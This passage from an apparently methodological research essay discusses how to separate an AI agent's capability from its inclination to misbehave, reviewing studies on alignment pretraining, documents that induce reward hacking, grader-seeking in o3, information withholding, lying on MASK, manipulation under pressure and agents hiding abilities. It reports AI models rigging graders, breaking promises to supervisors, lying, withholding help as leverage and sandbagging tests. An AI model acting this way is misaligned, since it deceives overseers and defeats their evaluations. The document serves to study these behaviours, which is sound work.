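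Researchers should choose budgets so that the two kinds of agent overlap in capability, with larger budgets for the non-human-data agents if necessary. Overlap makes the estimate more precise and less dependent on the shape of the line. Suppose hacking rates vary by about 5 points for reasons unrelated to capability or data. With 20 agents of each kind and the same range of capability in both groups, the margin of error on g would be about 3 points either way. If the groups' average capabilities were 30 points apart, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the margin would be nearly 6 points, and researchers could easily miss a 5-point effect.

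As with matching, researchers should vary capability by more than one route, and check that each route gives the same slope.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies this approach on a small scale to models made for the experiment. It examines whether fine-tuning made models behave worse or just made them less able to recall facts and resist misleading users. Across four behaviours, models that lost more capability tended to shift further towards misconduct, but the correlations were weak, from −0.27 to −0.04. The study also compares models trained in similar ways on different content, and finds that the content affected behaviour more than lost capability alone could explain.

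It flags a result as possibly confounded when a model's capability score falls more than 5 points below that of the model it started from. In the two-agent example, a 5-point loss of capability would raise hacking by 2 points. That increase is tolerable if researchers are looking for an effect of 20 points, but not if they are looking for one of 5.

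## Changing a small part of the pretraining data

Replacing all of an agent's human text changes its capability so much that researchers have to correct for the change. They could instead alter about 1% of the text. If capability barely changes, they have little to correct. In the two-agent example, a one-point difference in capability would bias the comparison by only 0.4 points, and errors in the slope would barely affect the result.

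### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The fullest published example is *Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues. They suspected that language models learn how to behave as an AI partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive people or seize power. To test this, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining.

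The four main models differed in their pretraining data about AI. One was trained on the ordinary text. Another was trained on that text without the documents that a keyword list flagged as AI-related, about 9% of the data, and with other documents repeated to fill the space. The last two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

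The test had 4,174 questions, each of which put the model in a situation with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers had language models write about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. In each document, an AI in a similar situation chose one action and the text explained why. The other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook chapters, had no such documents.

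The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | Post-trained, matching documents | Post-trained, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
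| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

("Matching documents" means that the questions had synthetic documents written for them, whether or not a given model read any.)

The benefits of the aligned examples and of filtering carried over to the textbook questions, but the harm from the misaligned examples did not. All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and several hundred thousand pairs of better and worse answers. The model with aligned examples kept most of its advantage, but the one with misaligned examples ended up better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A dataset can therefore have the opposite effect on the finished model from its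 effect on the base model.

They also tried adding the documents much later, by training a fully trained base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. On the questions with matching documents, the base model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 1% of the time, and the one trained on misaligned examples chose it 74% of the time. After post-training, the rates were 9% and 43%, so in this case post-training did not remove the harm.

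Some of these effects probably depend on how closely the documents resemble the test. Tice and colleagues also added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than the main documents. They say this may be mainly because the main documents were more similar to the test questions.

### Could a loss of skill explain the result?

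Tice and colleagues say that changes in capability do not confound their main results. Average scores across seven benchmarks differed only slightly. The model trained on ordinary text scored 0.49, the filtered model scored 0.48, and the models trained with aligned examples scored between 0.45 and 0.47.

Scores on some benchmarks fell by more than the average. Adding aligned examples throughout training lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 0.85 to 0.74, and the score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, from 0.66 to 0.55. In the two-agent example, an 11-point loss would change hacking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the direct effect.

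The capability scores also cover only post-trained models, while the main result, the fall from 45% to 9%, is in base models. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of a four-point drop could be due to chance.

The researchers' claim is still probably right. They asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that understood nothing would choose the misaligned action about half the time. A loss of skill would therefore move the rate towards 50%, and can't explain a drop from 45% to 9%.

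Guessing could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, and the 45% may also include a lot of guessing. The model trained on ordinary text was the most inclined to favour an answer because of its position, which also pulls the rate towards 50%. Part of the drop from 45% to 31% after filtering could therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than better ones. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 74% from late misaligned examples, since it would have given a lower figure.

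The clearest comparison is between the model trained on aligned examples and the one trained on misaligned examples. Both were trained on equal amounts of the same kinds of document about the same situations, and only the AI's behavior in those documents differed. Comparing either model with one trained on ordinary text mixes the effect of that behavior with the effect of 5.5 billion extra tokens of synthetic writing about AI. The aligned and misaligned models averaged 0.45 and 0.46 on the benchmarks, but as base models they chose the misaligned action 9% and 51% of the time. They were less closely matched on some individual benchmarks, such as school mathematics, where they scored 0.30 and 0.37.

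The late versions of these two models make an even better pair. They started from the same checkpoint, so chance events in the first 550 billion tokens of training can't explain the differences between them. Their benchmark averages were 0.47 and 0.49, and their rates of misaligned choices were 1% and 74%. Repeating the training on only the last billion tokens with several random seeds would also take far less compute than training whole models again.

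Multiple-choice questions also remove some of the influence of skill, because the model is shown both actions and doesn't have to find a hack. But choosing a letter isn't the same as acting, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. None had the safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect. Afterwards, they did not differ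 significantly in capability on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the models ranked in the expected order, with those trained on the aligned documents doing best and those trained on the misaligned ones doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

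The pattern did not hold on tests that were less similar to the documents. In conversations, the model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on aligned documents blackmailed less in a scenario that gave it an incentive to threaten someone, but the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, including impossible programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

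OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment more salient to the model, so it learned good behaviour more easily in later training. If so, adding documents about AI mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Researchers who compared only the aligned documents with no documents would have credited the improvement to good examples.

This result is a serious problem for predicting hacking from multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't show that pretraining data has no lasting effect on behavior. OpenAI tested one set of documents, added at one point in training, and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The original study also had no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the two studies differ in post-training as well as model size.

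### Documents that describe reward hacking

An earlier experiment at Anthropic measured hacking more directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the training of several base models on two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that often hacks its reward and the other a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length without demonstrating it, so a model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

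The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents about a hacking Claude | After documents about an honest Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

These rates include some doubtful cases. One criterion was whether the model had used "overly complex or pretentious language", which an honest writer might also use. A clearer test let the model overwrite the function that graded its program. After light training on the answer format, Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases if its earlier training data described a hacking Claude, 0.01% if it described an honest one, and 0.02% if it described neither.

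Hu and colleagues noticed that models trained on the documents wrote fewer correct Python programs than models not trained on them, so comparing them with the untouched model partly measures a difference in skill. But one set of documents increased hacking and the other decreased it, so a loss of skill common to both can't explain both changes. Comparing models trained on the two sets is again more informative, although the sets differed in length, with 150 million tokens about the hacking Claude and 92 million about the honest one. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, so the extra length probably made little difference.

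The smallest model shows how low skill can hide an effect. The documents about an honest Claude didn't reduce the model's hacking, but between 10% and 15% of its answers were off topic. Hu and colleagues think the model was too weak for the test to register a change.

More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the grading function fell to zero or close to it, though a small increase in subtler hacking remained. In a separate experiment, models trained to be helpful then went through reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking. All of them learned to hack more, but those earlier trained on documents about Claude hacking reasoned about reward much more often. The documents may therefore have left a tendency that ordinary tests did not detect until later training brought it out.

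### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Small changes in data can also reveal a disposition a model already has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether models try to do what people want or what they think the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. As long as it rewards what people want, both kinds of model behave identically.

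The researchers therefore taught two copies of a model opposite things. In one version of the experiment, the first copy was trained on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy was trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The researchers matched the two sets in length, number and tone, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

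*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is the feature, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, D is the developer or another authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

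Both authorities have to be in the documents because Højmark and colleagues found in early trials that a model taught only what one authority wanted often concluded that the others wanted the same. A model that started writing comprehensions might then have been trying to please its users. Documents in which the grader and another authority want conflicting things remove that explanation.

This design controls for capability unusually well. The copies have the same original weights and nearly the same extra training, so neither should be noticeably better at writing comprehensions. Subtracting one rate from the other also cancels out any general habit the copies share, such as a tendency to use loops.

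Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents here set task completion against honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
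|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers prefer to report most gaps in log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Believing that the grader rewards completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. Across 14 programming tests, the gap between the grader and other authorities tended to widen during training, while gaps between pairs such as users and leadership stayed fairly flat.

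Capability is again a confound when we compare the two checkpoints. The late one had more training and may have been better at recalling what it had read and applying it to a task. If so, a model that always favored the grader would show a larger gap as its recall improved. The flat gaps between other authorities are only partial evidence against this explanation, because a model that favors neither users nor leadership will show no gap however well it recalls their wishes. Højmark and colleagues report that recall stayed low on some tests, so it would help to compare checkpoints that recalled the documents equally well.

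The method passed a check on models whose dispositions the researchers knew. They trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

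In principle, researchers could measure this gap in an agent pretrained on human text and in one pretrained on star measurements, then compare the two. But if the star-trained agent couldn't read the documents, its gap would be zero whatever its disposition.

### Matched controls, and what later training leaves behind

The principle of changing content and holding everything else steady also applies to fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as false medical advice and insecure code. For 12 of these sets, it also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. These controls are stronger evidence than the paper's finding that lost capability correlates only weakly with misconduct.

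It measures each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse,

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate),

so a rise from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25. For hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, where lost knowledge could look like misconduct, the bad examples produced an average shift of 0.26. The controls shifted by −0.02.

The controls were meant to lose a similar amount of capability, but on average they gained 0.1 percentage points while the models with bad examples lost 1.4. This difference of 1.5 points still seems much too small to explain the difference in behaviour, given how weakly capability and behaviour were related across models. The average is less reassuring for Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift in behaviour and lost 6.7 points of capability. Its control for insecure code, which covered the same subject with different prompts,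 also shifted, by 0.275, so training on code of any kind may have caused some of the change there.

Evidence from reward models suggests that two agents can still differ after identical later training, even in what that training covers. Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the same human preferences and settings. They then gave the reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer.

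The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. The original pretrained models already differed in the same way. Training on 77,000 preferences narrowed the gap during roughly the first third of the run, and then the gap stayed about the same. Offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took around 100,000 preferences or more, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

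Llama and Gemma differ in size and design as well as in data, and Christian and colleagues started from versions that had already had some post-training. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from the pretraining text. It does show that different models can remain different after identical further training, so a difference that began in pretraining could persist.

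A reward model built on a language model could also pass human values to a star-trained agent, just as conversations with Claude could.

### Human text compared with human text

The filtered model's training data in *Alignment Pretraining* contained very little about AI, but it still included stories, arguments and advice in which people kept or broke promises. Experiments like these can show that particular content within human text changes how a model behaves, but not how an agent would behave if it had been trained on no human text.

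We can't get that answer by scaling up the effect of a 1% change. The added documents presumably work because the model has learned from the rest of the text what a promise or a supervisor is. The same documents would have little effect on a network trained only on star measurements. A 36-point effect from 1% of the data could therefore depend heavily on the other 99%.

The documents also describe what AIs do, while the human-imitation hypothesis is about learning from what people do. A closer test would vary human conduct. Researchers could train one model on extra accounts of people who cheated when they had the chance, and another on accounts of people who declined to cheat in the same situations. If the accounts matched in length, subject and difficulty, the two models should end up about equally capable, and researchers could then compare how often each model rigged its tests.

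Even then, both models would have learned from people. Removing half of all writing about human behaviour would come closer to the original question, but it would probably bring back a large difference in capability.

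## Testing ability and inclination in the same task

Researchers can compare two agents, even when they differ greatly in skill, by checking what each can do on each task. In the earlier example of the locksmith and the accountant, if we count only the doors each person could have opened, only the locksmith remains in the comparison.

### Counting only what an agent can do

Researchers give each agent two tests on every task. In the ability test, they tell the agent to hack the task and see whether it succeeds. In the inclination test, they give a fresh copy of the agent the same task without mentioning hacks and see whether it uses one anyway. Then

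conditional hacking rate = (tasks it could hack and did hack unprompted) / (tasks it could hack).

Suppose two invented agents each attempt 100 tasks, and neither hacks unprompted on a task where it failed the ability test.

| Pretraining | Could hack | Hacked unprompted | Raw rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 80 | 12 | 12% | 15% |
| Non-human data | 20 | 12 | 12% | 60% |

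The two agents hack at the same raw rate, but the text-trained agent passes up most of the hacks available to it, while the other agent uses most of the few it can manage.

In the earlier model, where the hacking rate is n × f × d, this method accounts for f, the chance of finding a hack, but not n, the chance of getting stuck. Researchers can measure n by running each agent on a version of the task with the exploit removed. Suppose the text-trained agent fails 24 of its 80 tasks and the other agent fails 16 of its 20. If they hack only when stuck, their rates become 12 out of 24 (50%) and 12 out of 16 (75%), and the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 25.

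Counting an unprompted hack as proof of ability when the agent failed the ability test on that task biases the rate upward. Suppose an agent can hack 40 tasks and hacks 12 of them unprompted, a true rate of 30%. An unreliable ability test detects only 20 of the 40, including 6 of the 12. The estimate is then 6 out of 20, still 30%. Adding the other six hacks to both numbers gives 12 out of 26, or 46%.

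### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) used a similar pair of tests to study cooperation. They put ten copies of a language model in a simulated company for 20 rounds and divided 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, among them. Each copy always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. On its turn, a copy could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times.

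An agent lost nothing by sending, because it kept its own copy. It also gained nothing, because its revenue came only from the tasks it submitted. A purely selfish agent would therefore be indifferent to sending, unlike in a social dilemma, and an agent that cared even slightly about the others would send. Every agent was also instructed to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

A simple program that requested everything it needed, sent everything requested and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50% as many, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, performance correlated at just 0.16 with LMArena ratings. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

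Yadav and colleagues scripted one side of the exchange at a time to distinguish models that would not cooperate from models that could not. With scripted requests, software asked every holder for every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. With scripted replies, software granted every request, and the agents decided what to request and when to submit.

| Model | No script | Scripted requests | Scripted replies |
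|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once software made the requests, so its main weakness was making them itself. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did well only when software sent the information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understood the task but withheld information.

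### How far the separation holds

The scripted-request test measures more than willingness to send, because agents still had to submit their own tasks. In that test, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces. It completed 31 tasks, so it could have completed about 73, or 36% of the optimum. Confusion or an overload of messages seems the more likely cause. Selfishness can't explain the unsubmitted tasks, since submitting was the only way for an agent to earn revenue.

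The score also makes agents look more reluctant than they are. o3 answered 62% of scripted requests. If each piece arrived with that probability, all four would arrive about 15% of the time (0.62⁴). This calculation is rough because agents had more than one round to respond, but it shows how a model that usually helps can still score close to zero.

The result for o3-mini is the hardest to explain. Without a script, it answered 95% of requests, which looks very cooperative. With scripted requests, it answered only 77% and its score fell from 50% to 17%, although its weights were the same. The script sent requests to every holder at once, so the agents may have struggled with the extra messages. Whatever the cause, the script changed the behaviour it was supposed to isolate.

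Other evidence supports the diagnosis for o3 but not for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found it in 39% of o3's entries, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. They also paid agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which could hardly have happened if o3 had been unable to send information. The bonus raised o3-mini's output by only 20%, slightly less than the 25% gain from spelling out the best procedure.

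So o3 probably had the ability to help more but lacked the inclination, while o3-mini's low score may largely reflect difficulty with the scripted version. GPT-5-mini falls between the two. Its output rose by 75% with the bonus and 99% with the procedure, but the procedure included an instruction to send requested information, so it could have improved either ability or inclination.

### Checking what a model believes before testing whether it lies

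A person who says something false but believes it isn't lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore check what a model believes before they test its honesty. Several of these researchers had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

The benchmark has 1,500 cases. In each, the model answers a neutral factual question three times, then usually answers related questions. Consistent answers count as a belief. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. If the model's statement contradicts its belief, it counts as a lie.

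Among the ten leading models highlighted, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87% with factual accuracy and −60% with honesty.

But that honesty score is one minus the share of all cases in which the model lied, including cases where it had no belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases and was honest in 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was honest in 47.6%. Claude lied twice as often overall, but among cases that ended in either a lie or an honest answer, Claude lied in 36% and Llama in 49%. This ratio only approximates how often each model lies when it has a belief, because it also leaves out evasive answers from models that did have one.

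When Ren and colleagues removed the cases in which a model had no belief, larger models still lied more, but the correlation was weaker. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, still uses the original score, which Scale Labs acknowledges is higher for models with unclear beliefs.

The relationship between lying and capability also seems to have changed as developers released new models. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, compared leaderboard scores with three capability benchmarks and found correlations of 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, so the more capable models tended to lie less. The top models on the leaderboard now avoid lying in about 96% of cases. The post used different models and capability measures from the original study, but a relationship that changes sign so easily probably depends more on how developers train their models than on skill.

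Some apparent lies may not be lies. A model may treat a pressure prompt as an invitation to play a character, and a prompt can change what the model believes (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*). Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that offered new evidence. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with their labels 84% of the time. Anthropic, which used MASK scenarios in its own research, argues that the contradiction is a problem whether we call it lying or inconsistency. That gives developers a good reason to care about the result, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

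A model that scores high on honesty isn't necessarily bad at deceiving. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored well on MASK but had about average win rates when they played an impostor who had to fool the other players. Results on one honesty test also don't necessarily predict results on another. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between lying on MASK and pretending to comply with requests (−0.27), although the reported p-value implies a sample of only about nine models.

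### Balanced advice under pressure

In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) paired prompts about ten invented local disputes, such as those over bike lanes and a homeless shelter. Some prompts tested ability by asking for a fair compromise or for the most manipulative strategy on a list. The Claude models given these prompts scored at or near the maximum.

Other prompts asked for a two-minute statement on behalf of one side. One version asked for openness about the strongest opposing concern, while another asked for the "sharpest possible framing", with brief caveats and little space for the opposition. An AI judge scored each statement from 1 to 5.

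Across seven models, the second version raised the manipulation score by 1.17 points and lowered the score for representing dissent by 1.67. GPT-5.4's dissent score fell from 5.0 to 3.2. It had just written balanced statements about the same disputes, so it clearly had the skill. But a model that shortens the caveats when asked to is partly following instructions, so the drop overstates any inclination to manipulate.

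When Shah and colleagues then added a general instruction to represent opposing concerns accurately and avoid manipulation, GPT-5.4's dissent score rose to 4.4 under the same pressure. The model could therefore meet most of the user's request and still treat the opposition fairly, but didn't do so by default.

Their results also show why a change in score needs an ability check. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, scored just 2.9 on dissent without any pressure, so its score had much less room to fall. Its drop of only 0.2 points under pressure therefore doesn't show that it resisted. Refusals can also mislead. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request to invent a false consensus, yet its score fell from 5.0 to 2.8 under the subtler pressure. Because the test used ten disputes and a Claude model as the main judge, the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

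### How much inclination adds to prediction

Researchers can model ability and inclination together instead of discarding the tasks an agent can't do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested how much this improves predictions of success. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. A model did well by answering when it could and declining otherwise.

The researchers rated each question on 18 kinds of ability it required, and on inclination, meaning how ready a model should be to answer when unsure. For each language model, they trained one program to predict success from the ability ratings alone and another to predict it from the ability and inclination ratings together. A program's score was how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding the inclination rating raised the average score by about 0.02,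 from 0.67 to 0.69 for models with neutral instructions.

On six ordinary benchmarks, ratings for three propensities improved predictions by only 0.0015 when the prediction program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, but by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a new benchmark.

These gains are small, but success on an exam question depends mostly on ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings. We can also infer little about hacking from a small gain in predicting correct answers, because an agent may be able both to hack and to refrain from hacking.

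### Agents that hide an ability

An agent may fail an ability test on purpose, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models concealed their capabilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains why success is stronger evidence than failure. An agent that can't tell two situations apart must respond to both in the same way, so if they call for different responses, it will get at least one wrong. But an agent that can tell them apart may still choose to respond wrongly. Success therefore shows ability, while failure may reflect inability or unwillingness.

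Hiding ability can bias the conditional rate in either direction. Suppose the text-trained agent in the table refuses, on principle, to demonstrate 50 of the 68 hacks that it never uses unprompted. Its conditional rate rises to 12 out of 30, or 40%, so refusing makes it look more inclined to hack. A cunning agent could instead fail the ability test on exactly the 12 tasks it intends to hack, which would reduce its rate to zero.

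One reply is to briefly train a copy of each agent to hack, using other tasks, and then give the copy the ability test. Researchers would still measure inclination in the original. Rewarding the copy for hacking should overcome most refusals.

Training can create an ability as well as reveal one. If a copy can hack 75 of the 100 tasks after seeing 20 examples, the original could probably hack most of them already. If the copy needs 20,000 examples, the training probably taught it how. There is no sharp line between these cases, so researchers should report the conditional rate after several amounts of training. They could also offer a reward within the task, as Yadav and colleagues did with their bonus, which gives an agent a reason to show its ability and leaves its weights unchanged.

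### Agents that cannot read the instructions

All the experiments in this section used language models and written prompts. An agent pretrained on star measurements might know how to rig a test but fail to understand an instruction to do so. Researchers would then mistake its failure to understand the instruction for an inability to rig the test.

Brief training helps here too, because a reward can take the place of an instruction. Both agents' copies should learn from rewards alone, since instructions would give the text-trained copy an advantage. The star-trained copy may need more practice, but this won't affect the inclination of the original agent.

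Researchers can remove language from a test of cooperation by scripting one side of the interaction. In a simple game, a scripted partner could light a lamp whenever it needed an item, and the agent could press a button to send one. Sending an item would not affect the agent's own reward. An agent that never pressed the button might be unhelpful, or it might not have realised that the partner benefited. To check, researchers could reward a copy of the agent for the partner's score and see how quickly it starts sending items.

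A script could also carry out the first part of a programming job and hand over to the agent with the test file already open, so that neither agent has to discover the exploit. But o3-mini's results suggest that a script can alter an agent's behaviour, so researchers should compare scripted and unscripted runs wherever both agents can manage without the script.

### Different agents, different cases

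The conditional rates of 15% and 60% come from different sets of tasks. The text-trained agent's 80 tasks probably include subtle exploits, while the other agent's 20 may mostly contain obvious ones that every agent is inclined to use. Pretraining data affects which tasks an agent can hack, which creates the selection problem that Montgomery and colleagues described.

MASK has the same weakness. Larger models have beliefs about a greater number of obscure facts, so removing the questions on which a model has no belief leaves each model with a different set. Ren and colleagues think larger models tend to lie about the additional facts they know. If so, the larger models might be no less honest than the smaller ones about the facts that both know.

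The best reply is to compare the agents only on tasks that both can hack. In experiments on people, researchers usually can't identify such a group directly, because each person receives only one treatment. With agents, researchers can give both every task and see which ones both can hack. Suppose the text-trained agent can hack all 20 of the tasks that the other agent can, and the other agent hacks 60% of them unprompted. If the text-trained agent's 12 unprompted hacks are all among those 20, its rate is also 60% and the apparent difference disappears. If only 3 of the 12 are, its rate is 15% and the difference remains.

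Both agents should also be about equally reliable at the hacks in the shared set. An agent that succeeds at a hack in 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so it may pass a lenient ability test. But in a single unprompted run it would succeed only 20% of the time even if it always tried, which could be mistaken for a weak inclination to hack. Requiring success in nearly every attempt on the ability test avoids this mistake, as does counting attempted hacks in the inclination test.

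How researchers build the tasks can introduce a similar bias. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no misconduct in their first scenarios and had to adjust them until some appeared. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, misconduct will tend to fall by chance alone. They therefore tested their changes on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. Researchers comparing agents with different pretraining should likewise develop exploits using both kinds of agent, or the tasks may suit one kind better.

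Comparing agents only on tasks that both can hack leaves much less data. If only a fifth of the tasks qualify, researchers will need 1,000 tasks to obtain 200 usable ones. With a small sample, the estimates are imprecise. An agent that hacks 12 out of 20 tasks has an estimated rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.
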